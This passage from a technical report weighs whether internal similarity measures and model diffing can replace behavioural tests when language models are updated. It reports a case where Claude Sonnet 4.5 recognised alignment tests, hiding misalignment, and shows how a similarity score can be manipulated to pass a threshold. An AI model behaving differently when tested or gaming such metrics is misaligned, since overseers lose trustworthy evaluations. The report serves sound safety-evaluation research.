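The framework therefore also calls for calibrated claims, which state whether the evidence is correlational or comes from an intervention, and what assumptions it depends on. A developer can defend the claim that two versions showed no difference at certain layers on certain prompts, but that evidence falls well short of showing that the new version behaves like the old one.

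In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise want researchers to validate internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. Their wider concern is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. If a small internal difference exempted a model from testing, developers would have a reason to penalise changes to the model's internals during training. The score would then improve whether or not the model behaved more safely.

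### What interpretability researchers trust their tools to do

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who build interpretability tools. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, used to think that looking inside models was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He writes mainly about future systems far more capable than people, but several of his reasons apply to present ones. Models can spread a concept across many neurons, and the best tools for separating concepts make errors. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because a researcher might have missed one. Nanda asks whether ruling one out would require understanding 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%.

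One commenter on the post said the best explanations so far account for no more than 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. Another asked about linear probes, which had detected deception with 95–99% accuracy in one study. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of data in new generations of models, though they might do so in a well-studied domain on a well-studied model. His answer weakens the case for skipping tests after a major release, when the model is new and the developer wants to know how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

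In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he finds simple and boring but effective, and called for a portfolio of methods. His team at Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about one suspicious incident instead of trying to clear a whole model. A developer who skips tests because a comparison found no problems is relying on it to clear the whole model. The team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It sees promise in model diffing for directing researchers' attention to what changed and for showing safety researchers what their own techniques did to a model.

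The same team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why the missing threshold matters. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what level of error would be good enough or for what purpose. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but when it tried them on concrete tasks, this was mostly false.

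### Comparing behaviour directly

The basic case for testing behaviour, made by a commenter on Nanda's post, is that if two models gave the same results on every possible input, and those results were safe, there would be nothing left to worry about. Internals become relevant only because nobody can test every input. But a developer with both versions can compare their outputs on any text without writing questions or marking answers, so running out of labelled test items is no reason to turn to activations. Experiments are needed to show whether internals reveal anything more than such a comparison does.

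Testing every input is even harder when a model works through tools. A coding agent might open a file, edit it, run the program, read the error message and try again. Each result becomes part of the next input, so an early difference between two versions can make the rest of their runs differ. If the modified model had a 1% chance at each step of making a choice its predecessor would not have made, about 63% of 100-step runs would include at least one such choice.

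When two models' activations are compared on fixed text, both models read the same transcript. If the predecessor wrote it, the modified model never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices. The team at Google DeepMind says that most mechanistic methods implicitly study a single pass through the network, whereas most interesting behaviour in leading models now involves long written reasoning. Each word the model samples affects what follows, and rerunning it from the same point often produces a quite different continuation. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar complaint about studies that examine one predicted word at a time. Both groups favour interpretability research, and the DeepMind team thinks the problem can be solved.

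Recording activations during live runs would not fully solve this problem, because the two versions would soon receive different inputs and could no longer be compared like for like. A developer could instead record the modified model's runs and feed those transcripts to the predecessor. Both versions would then be compared on the same inputs, including situations that only the modified model gets into. But the developer would already have run the modified model through the whole task, which is a large part of the work of a behavioural test.

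This argument justifies keeping only some behavioural tests. A list of multiple-choice questions does not reproduce long interactions either, so keeping it requires a different justification.

### The precedent of neuron coverage

Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite executes, because a line that no test has run may contain an undetected bug. This measure is of little use for neural networks, where almost any input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a set threshold on at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that the suite covers.

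Pei and colleagues found that the full set of 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. They concluded that neuron coverage measured a test suite's thoroughness much better than code coverage did. They also used neuron coverage to guide a search for new inputs on which networks disagreed. The evidence of a possible fault was still a difference in outputs, and the internal measure only helped to find it.

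By 2019 other researchers had developed finer versions. One, k-multisection coverage, takes the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and counts how many the test suite reaches. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, a suite that produces outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 covers two of the five sections. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, such as 12, because unusual activity may accompany unusual behaviour. Other versions track pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, for example by checking whether a change of sign in one changes the sign of the other.

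All these measures assume that a suite that exercises more of a network's internal states also tests it better. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) challenges that assumption in its title. The result means that a developer cannot take a high coverage score as a sign of a robust network, that is, one that withstands small changes to its inputs. It does not by itself refute neuron coverage, because robustness is different from a suite's ability to find faults. The question remained open, and *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) took it up again.

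The coverage measures remain in use. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, provide a tool that calculates six of them and present its reports as a way to judge whether testing is adequate. They tried it on image classifiers and on networks for autonomous systems. There is much less evidence for language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) says that the use of these criteria on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is still largely unexplored, nine years after they were first proposed.

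Doubts about neuron coverage don't carry over directly to model diffing, because neuron coverage describes how a test suite exercises one model, while diffing describes how two models differ. A latent is also a better candidate for predicting behaviour than a raw neuron that happened to exceed a threshold. But researchers had a precise, intuitive score for neuron coverage, and several refinements of it, before they had settled what a high score predicted. The same could happen with a score for internal change between versions.

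### How supporters of replacement reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. There are an enormous number of possible jailbreaks, and developers can currently find them only empirically. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Orgad and colleagues ask whether black-box testing alone can check for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. These are good reasons to doubt a clean behavioural record, but they describe what interpretability might one day do and do not show that present tools could replace behavioural tests.

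Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives supporters a stronger practical example. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Anthropic's existing alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A developer who relied on the original tests alone would have been badly misled. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case, in which this simple steering worked better than complex methods, to argue for judging interpretability methods by concrete tasks. But the researchers got the 8% figure by running the behavioural tests again on the altered model, so access to the internals improved the tests without making any of them unnecessary.

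Supporters of internal comparison can also object that critics apply a double standard. Critics want internal methods to have placebos, causal checks and validated thresholds, but many behavioural tests would not meet comparable demands. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning they no longer clearly separate the best models. A saturated benchmark that shows no change after an update is also weak evidence, so a developer might lose little by dropping it, with or without an internal comparison.

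Comparing versions may also require less than a full understanding of either. One commenter on Nanda's post argues that researchers don't need to list every mechanism in a model, only to tell whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation to the next. Another comment suggests that tools built for one version should keep working unless later training uses a sizeable fraction of the original computing power or is deliberately designed to defeat them. If both are right, the frequent internal checks that Oxford AIGI hopes for would take little work to maintain, but they would be informative only if their measurements changed when behaviour did.

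## Does internal similarity imply similar behaviour?

If two versions of a model have identical activations at some layer for a given input, and all later layers are the same in both, they must give the same output for that input. A developer who confirmed both conditions for every input in a test suite could skip the suite without losing any information.

After fine-tuning or quantisation, nearly every activation differs slightly. The developer needs a way to measure how much the internals have changed, and some reason to believe that a small change means the model behaves as before. Several measures exist, but each can show a small difference when behaviour has changed, or a large one when it hasn't.

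### Four measures of internal change

Weight distance is the simplest measure. The developer subtracts each of the predecessor's weights from its counterpart in the modified model, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. This takes very little computing because it doesn't require running either model on any inputs, but it also doesn't show which inputs the change affects. The distance would have been very small for the single training step that made Bakman and colleagues' fragile models unsafe.

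Cosine drift compares activations instead. The developer runs both versions on the same text and computes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their final-layer activation vectors. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Because each input gets its own score, drift is the only one of the four measures that can directly rank test items by risk.

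The best-known measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, introduced. It gives one score for a whole set of inputs. Let X be a table of the predecessor's activations at some layer, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same table for the modified model. The linear version of CKA is

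CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent way to compute it is to take, for each model, the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two resulting lists of numbers, so it equals 1 when both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern. The two models can have different numbers of neurons, because the lists depend only on the inputs.

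Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study which layers of different image networks correspond, and how representations change as networks get wider or deeper. These questions about architecture don't require a score that falls when one of a network's answers changes.

Procrustes distance is an older measure that also compares models over whole sets of inputs. It rotates or reflects one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining squared distance. If the developer first centres both sets of activations and scales each to a norm of 1, the result lies between 0 and 2.

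CKA and the scaled Procrustes distance both deliberately ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling of the activations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, explain that a measure should give equivalent representations the same score. For example, swapping two neurons should not count as a change, because neurons have no natural order. Researchers disagree about how much else to ignore. Some would ignore every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such transformations affect training, and that a measure that ignored them would treat very different representations as equivalent whenever a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

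### Different internals, same behaviour

Replacing two weights of 1 and 1 with 10 and 0.1 left a tiny network's outputs unchanged, and a similar replacement works for whole layers. In a network with two layers and no nonlinear step between them, the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W1 and the second multiplies the result by W2, so the output is W2·W1·x. If we replace W1 with A·W1 and W2 with W2·A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W2·A⁻¹·A·W1·x. A⁻¹ and A cancel, so the output is the same as before for every input, although the activations between the layers have changed from W1·x to A·W1·x.

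The apparent size of this change depends on A and on the measure, as this report's own calculations show. If A reverses the sign of every activation, cosine drift is 2, its maximum, for every input, and every weight changes by twice its own size. CKA stays at 1 and Procrustes distance at 0, because reversing every sign is a rotation or reflection, which affects neither measure. In a layer of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, if A multiplies one neuron by 10, CKA falls to 0.71 even though the outputs are still the same.

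Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers in most places, which rules out most choices of A. But reordering the neurons always works, and attention heads in language models contain pairs of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, so any invertible A works there. Fine-tuning starts from the predecessor's weights, and there is no particular reason it would transform them in this way. A fresh training run can easily end up with a different arrangement, so these false alarms are more likely between successive releases than after a small update. They lead to unnecessary testing but don't hide any regression.

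### Similar internals, different behaviour

The opposite error, missing a real change in behaviour, is the dangerous one, and the loss of a single rare feature can cause it. The following example is also this report's own calculation. Suppose a layer of the predecessor represents two uncorrelated features. The first has a variance of 1 across inputs. The second equals 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on all others. The second feature might mark requests for help with making a poison, and a later layer might give it a large weight, so that the model refuses whenever the feature is present. A modification then deletes the second feature and changes nothing else.

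The second feature has a variance of 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999. The number of inputs cancels out, so ‖YᵀX‖² is 1, ‖YᵀY‖ is 1, and ‖XᵀX‖ is the square root of 1 + 0.000999². Linear CKA is therefore about 0.9999995. A reader would take that score to mean "no change", yet the model now answers the requests it used to refuse.

Procrustes distance does better here, at about 0.001 on its scale of 0 to 2. That is some 2,000 times as large as CKA's shortfall from 1, because CKA squares the variances and so shrinks small features much further. But an ordinary update would probably move the common features by more than 0.001, which would hide the difference. Cosine drift would be zero on 999 of 1,000 inputs and clearly above zero on the other one. The average over all inputs would hide this, but the maximum would show it if the set contained such an input. If a developer drew 900 inputs at random,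 as many as Xu and Wu used, there would be a 41% chance that none had the feature.

Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. The example is consistent with this, since the representations do differ, but the difference disappears when a formula reduces thousands of inputs to one number.

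The same reduction makes CKA easy to manipulate. The survey reports that researchers have changed the score greatly by moving the activations of a single input, and have set it to values chosen beforehand, with almost no change in the network's behaviour. For example, if 1,000 inputs have two uncorrelated features of variance 1, moving one average input 100 units along one feature lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.13, by this report's calculation. If the moved input stays on the same side of every decision boundary, no answer changes. A developer could similarly manipulate the score upwards to pass a threshold, which is the problem with targets that Ulurmak and Kurban describe.

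### Testing the measures against behaviour

These constructed cases show that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) was an early effort to measure this. It tested whether each similarity measure responds to changes that affect what the network can do and does not respond to other changes.

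In their first experiment, they removed principal components, the independent directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They tracked how well a simple classifier could still predict a sentence's sentiment from that layer. Their baseline was the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA distance did not exceed this baseline until 97% of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. Procrustes distance exceeded it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

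A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), finds the directions in the two models that correlate most strongly. It exceeded its yardstick after only 55% of the components had been removed, when accuracy was 75%. But it had the opposite fault, because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

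Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each, they took a set of networks or layers, chose the best performer as a reference, and used rank correlation to check whether those internally further from the reference also differed more from it in performance. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What varied | What was measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
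|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT training seed and layer | classifier reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT training seed and deleted components | classifier reading sentiment from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | the model's accuracy on trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT training and fine-tuning seeds | the model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
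| BERT training and fine-tuning seeds | the model's accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image network training seed | the model's accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The correlations are high in the first two rows, where "behaviour" means how much information a separate classifier can extract from the layer. They are much lower in the other four rows, where "behaviour" means how accurate the model itself is on unfamiliar data, which is what a regression test measures.

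The third row is the most encouraging for skipping tests. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences alone, yet these distances gave some indication of poor accuracy on the trick sentences. When the original training seed varied too, this indication largely disappeared. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be partly because accuracy varied less among those models, and small differences are harder to detect. A developer checking a routine update would usually be looking for small differences.

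The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to more similarity measures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) cites it as evidence that CKA, Procrustes distance and two other measures give meaningful results, but also that the choice of measure substantially affects the conclusion.

Their own experiments are less favourable to all four measures. They compared image classifiers trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool them. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the more robust models had more similar representations in the layer just before the final classifier, yet they agreed less often about what the pictures showed. The researchers then separated the images by whether two models agreed on them. On three of the four measures, including CKA and Procrustes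 distance, the representations were more similar for the images on which the models disagreed. The fourth measure, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours, showed more similarity for the images on which they agreed, but the typical difference was less than one neighbour.

The disagreement came from the final layer. When the researchers replaced it with a freshly trained one, the models agreed more often than the original classifiers had. These models were trained separately and had various architectures, so they differed more than most versions of a single model do. The result still matters for comparing versions, because a developer who compares activations just before the final layer will miss any change within it. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich recommend treating similarity scores as exploratory and using other methods to confirm what they suggest.

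Another method, model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other through a small trainable linear map, then measure how well the combination performs. This avoids the false alarm from the matrix A, since the map can learn to undo it. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Smith and colleagues that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still be stitched together successfully. Two versions of a model could therefore pass the stitching test even if one had begun to rely on a shortcut.

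To correct this, Athanasiadis and colleagues train the connecting map on artificial images, which start as random noise and are adjusted until their early activations nearly match those of real images. If the second network relies on cues that these images lack, the stitched network performs worse. Measured this way, robust and ordinary image networks were less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The experiments use only small image classifiers. The method also needs the stitched network's outputs on test images, so it works more as an additional behavioural test than as a substitute for one.

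### Predicting which answers an update breaks

Sheng and Lu ran the most direct test so far of whether changes in a model's internals predict regressions. Unlike these earlier studies, theirs compared successive releases of a language model item by item. They examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all in models with seven to nine billion parameters, plus the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. They tested each version on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA for multiple-choice knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming.

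Updates varied widely in the share of the old version's correct answers that they broke, so there was plenty of variation to predict. Mistral v0.3 failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems (55%) that v0.2 had solved, even though overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. At the other extreme, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 broke only 2.6% of the old version's correct answers on GSM8K.

Sheng and Lu compared two groups of signals. The first describes a single version's uncertainty, and its main member is confidence, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The second group compares the versions:

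- Output KL divergence measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities for the answer options are.
- Likelihood drift is the difference in the probability that the two versions give to the same written answer.
- Token-level KL divergence compares their full next-token probabilities along that answer.
- Representation drift is the cosine drift of their final-layer activations, and it is the only signal in this group that looks inside the models.

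They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A signal could score well just by duplicating the information in the new version's confidence, so they also ran an added-value test. They fitted one simple statistical model to predict flips from confidence alone and another to predict them from confidence and the signal, then compared the two on held-out items.

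Representation drift was available for only three of the five updates. The other two were jumps between generations, where a developer would most want guidance. The table shows the AUROC of confidence alone and, in brackets, the change after adding drift measured at the last token.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.83 (+0.009) | 0.82 (+0.041) | 0.83 (−0.046) |
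| GPQA | 0.66 (−0.008) | 0.67 (+0.004) | 0.70 (−0.020) |
| GSM8K | 0.65 (−0.009) | 0.69 (−0.002) | 0.78 (+0.009) |
| MATH | 0.61 (+0.025) | 0.63 (−0.006) | 0.57 (+0.013) |
| HumanEval | 0.76 (−0.063) | 0.70 (−0.138) | 0.75 (−0.010) |
| MBPP | 0.76 (−0.020) | 0.79 (−0.023) | 0.66 (−0.041) |

Adding drift made the predictions worse in 12 of the 18 cases. On GSM8K, drift alone never scored above 0.59, which Sheng and Lu call near random. Another internal signal, the spread of attention in the last layer, did no better. It changed the score on MMLU-Pro by between −0.070 and +0.001.

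One result goes against this pattern. When Sheng and Lu averaged the activations over the whole answer instead of using only the last token, drift scored 0.77 on GSM8K for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, almost as high as confidence. On MATH, for the same update, it added 0.135 to a weak baseline of 0.57, the largest gain from any signal on that benchmark. The activations therefore contained useful information about regressions for this update. But the same measure scored 0.61 and 0.50 on GSM8K for the other two updates, and a developer would not have known beforehand which update it suited.

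The output-based signals were also uneven. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually sufficient on GSM8K. Likelihood drift and token-level KL helped on MATH for three of the five updates and gave the most frequent gains on programming. The HumanEval results, however, are based on only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Combining all the comparison signals beat the best single one by more than 0.01 in only 4 of 30 cases.

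Output KL scored close to 1 on the multiple-choice tests, which is unsurprising because if the old answer was right, any different answer is wrong. Detecting a changed answer is then the same as detecting a change from right to wrong, so Sheng and Lu report output KL separately. On the full set of MMLU-Pro questions, where a changed answer may also be an improvement, the score for the symmetric version of this signal fell to between 0.67 and 0.77.

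In the same study, negative flips on MMLU-Pro were largely on questions that were hard for the old version, and its low confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. The link was weaker for mathematics and programming. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, it reversed on MMLU-Pro, with flips more common among answers for which the old model had high confidence.

Sheng and Lu propose using the signals after release through selective fallback, in which the developer keeps the old version running and sends it the riskiest 10% of requests. They tried this on three combinations of update and benchmark, none of which used activations as a signal. For Gemma on HumanEval, token-level KL caught 5 of the 17 negative flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while confidence caught none. For Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, confidence caught 40.0% and token-level KL 26.7%. For Llama on MBPP, likelihood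 drift caught twice as many flips as confidence, but accuracy stayed the same because sending requests to the old version also gives up some of the new version's improvements. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer would need separate data to choose one.

Fallback makes sense in deployment, where nobody has the right answers, but it is less useful for deciding what to test. For the mathematics and programming tasks, most of these signals require the modified model to write its answer first, and checking that answer against a stored solution or a unit test then takes little extra work.

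### Distances between a model and its quantised copies

Quantisation should be the easiest case, because the modified model approximates its predecessor and every weight has a counterpart. But the best evidence here concerns distances between outputs rather than between internals. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) argued that accuracy badly understates how much compression changes a model, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones nearly cancel out. It proposed also reporting KL divergence and the share of answers whose correctness changed.

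Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested how well measures of the distance between a model and its altered copy predict changed decisions, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. She ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their most likely next token differed. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29.

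KL divergence was less dependable. Suppose an update shifts every token's score by a small amount. The gap between the two leading tokens shifts by a similar amount, but KL grows with the square of that shift, so estimating the number of changed tokens from KL requires a square root. Reports usually average KL over all tokens before that step, and a few very large values can dominate the average. As a result, the number of changed tokens implied by a given KL varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose results came from different original models and texts, the one that changed more tokens had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%. The ratio for total variation held up in two tests she had planned in advance, except that it fell below 1 on program code for two new models.

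Even an accurate count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the answers got worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 quantised copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, which made some of the quantised models tested. Across all copies, a higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies close to the original, the ones a developer would consider releasing, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significantly different from zero. The researchers set the boundary of this group where the correlation stopped being significant, which makes its absence within the group less surprising. However, they found the same pattern with 14 variants of the measure.

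They explain it by splitting the change in score into two parts, the number of answers that change between right and wrong (V) and the fraction of those changes that are improvements (f). On a benchmark of N items, the score changes by V × (2f − 1) / N. In the regression table at the start of this report, 140 of 1,000 answers changed and 80 of those were improvements, so the score rose by 0.02, or two percentage points. KL tracked V well for the near-original copies of Qwen, with a correlation of 0.94, and moderately for those of Devstral, with a correlation of 0.55. It tracked f much less closely.

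Any distance measure, including CKA and cosine drift, has this limitation because it doesn't distinguish an improvement from a regression. The limitation matters less to a developer who only wants to show that little has changed. The number of negative flips can't exceed V, so a reliable sign that V is close to zero would be enough. But V was often far from zero even for copies that looked nearly identical. When the researchers compared one quantised Qwen with five others of similar quality, each pair had 163 to 190 programming problems that only one of the two solved. On those problems, the copy with the lower KL was the one that succeeded only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

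The predecessor's own test record may be a better guide to these changes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of 4-bit models in which quantisation reduced confidence mostly on items where the original model had already been unsure. Sheng and Lu found much the same for multiple-choice questions after ordinary updates. A developer who stored the predecessor's confidence along with its answers could choose the items it was unsure about for retesting without comparing internals.

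## Do model-diffing methods find the changes that matter?

Cosine drift, CKA and KL divergence measure how far apart two versions of a model are but don't show what changed. Researchers use model diffing to list the concepts that an update added, removed or put to a new use. A developer with such a list could retest only the behaviours that depend on those concepts. Researchers have made progress on keeping false entries off the list but have much less evidence about the changes it misses.

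### How a crosscoder sorts old concepts from new

Most of this work starts from the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues used to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. A crosscoder takes both models' activations at one layer on the same text and computes one strength for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one per model. To rebuild a model's activations, the crosscoder multiplies every latent's strength by its direction in that model and adds up the results. Training looks for the strengths and directions that minimise the average, over many texts, of

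‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ × (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

a and b are the activations of models A and B, and â and b̂ are the crosscoder's reconstructions of them, so the first two terms measure the reconstruction error for each model. The last term, the sparsity penalty, multiplies each latent's strength, fᵢ, by the combined length of its two directions and sums over all latents. This discourages the crosscoder from using many latents at once. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error.

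If a concept exists only in model B, a direction for it in model A would increase the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. Researchers can therefore classify a latent by dividing the length of its direction in B by the sum of the lengths of its directions in A and B. A ratio near 0.5 means the models share the latent, while a ratio near 1 means it belongs to B and near 0 means it belongs to A. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model if the ratio is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

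This rule assumes that a direction of zero length means the concept is absent from that model, but the sparsity penalty can also produce a zero-length direction when the concept is present.

### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens, and found both when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They call one Complete Shrinkage. For example, a concept might contribute 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, with a latent strength of 1 and λ set to 0.4. For a direction of length d, the base model's part of the loss is (0.2 − d)² + 0.4d, which is smallest when d is 0. The chat model's part is (1 − d)² + 0.4d, which is smallest when d is 0.8. The ratio is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

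The other fault, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty doesn't favour one shared latent over two separate ones. A shared latent with a strength of 1 and a length of 1 in each model adds λ × (1 + 1), or 2λ, to the loss. Two latents for the same concept, one for each model, add λ + λ, also 2λ. The crosscoder may then list a concept that both models share as both removed and added.

Minder and colleagues devised a check called Latent Scaling to detect these errors. They take the chat-model direction of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits part of the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model, then divide the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both.

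Minder and colleagues run the check twice for each latent. The first fit uses the error, which is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. It detects Complete Shrinkage, because a concept that the crosscoder wrongly treated as absent from the base model is still in the error. The second fit uses the reconstruction and detects Latent Decoupling, because other latents have reconstructed the concept there. They accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

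Most of the 3,176 latents that the standard crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed this check. Some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios similar to those of latents the models shared. The latents with the worst scores were also the hardest to interpret.

The remedy was to change how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. The standard version uses the L1 penalty in the formula. A BatchTopK crosscoder drops this penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch, here an average of 100 per text position. Nothing then pushes a weak direction to exactly zero, and using two latents for one concept takes up activations that could represent something else. Most of this version's chat-only latents passed both checks, and its error ratios were close to zero. The length ratio also became a usable guide, with correlations of 0.73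 and 0.87 with the two Latent Scaling ratios.

Many of the latents that passed have clear meanings. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another activates on the hostile remark but not on the requests for harmful instructions. A developer who found that an update had altered only the second latent would know which refusal tests to run first.

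Minder and colleagues saw similar L1 effects in models from the Llama 3 family and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained. These errors mostly cause false alarms. The few thousand exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet also came from an L1 crosscoder, so some may be concepts that both versions had.

Even with BatchTopK, these methods can mistake an old concept for a new one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that these methods can't distinguish the rotated concept from a new one. They advise treating every supposedly exclusive latent as a hypothesis that needs further tests.

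### Real changes that a crosscoder leaves out

A crosscoder can also fail to give a real change its own latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced this pattern with artificial activations whose underlying concepts they controlled. The pattern appeared when the crosscoder had about as many latents as concepts, or fewer, and disappeared when it had far more. Even their largest sparse autoencoders have too few latents to cover the concepts in a real language model.

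They attribute the pattern to how much each latent improves the training objective, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 5 in each model where it appears and adds 3 to the penalty for each. A shared latent then lowers the total by 4, and an exclusive one by 2. Because the number of latents is limited, training favours the shared one. An exclusive latent is learned only if it explains a lot of the error, so it tends to combine several concepts. A rare concept, such as the poison feature in the CKA example, explains very little of the total error, so an update could remove it without any latent showing the change.

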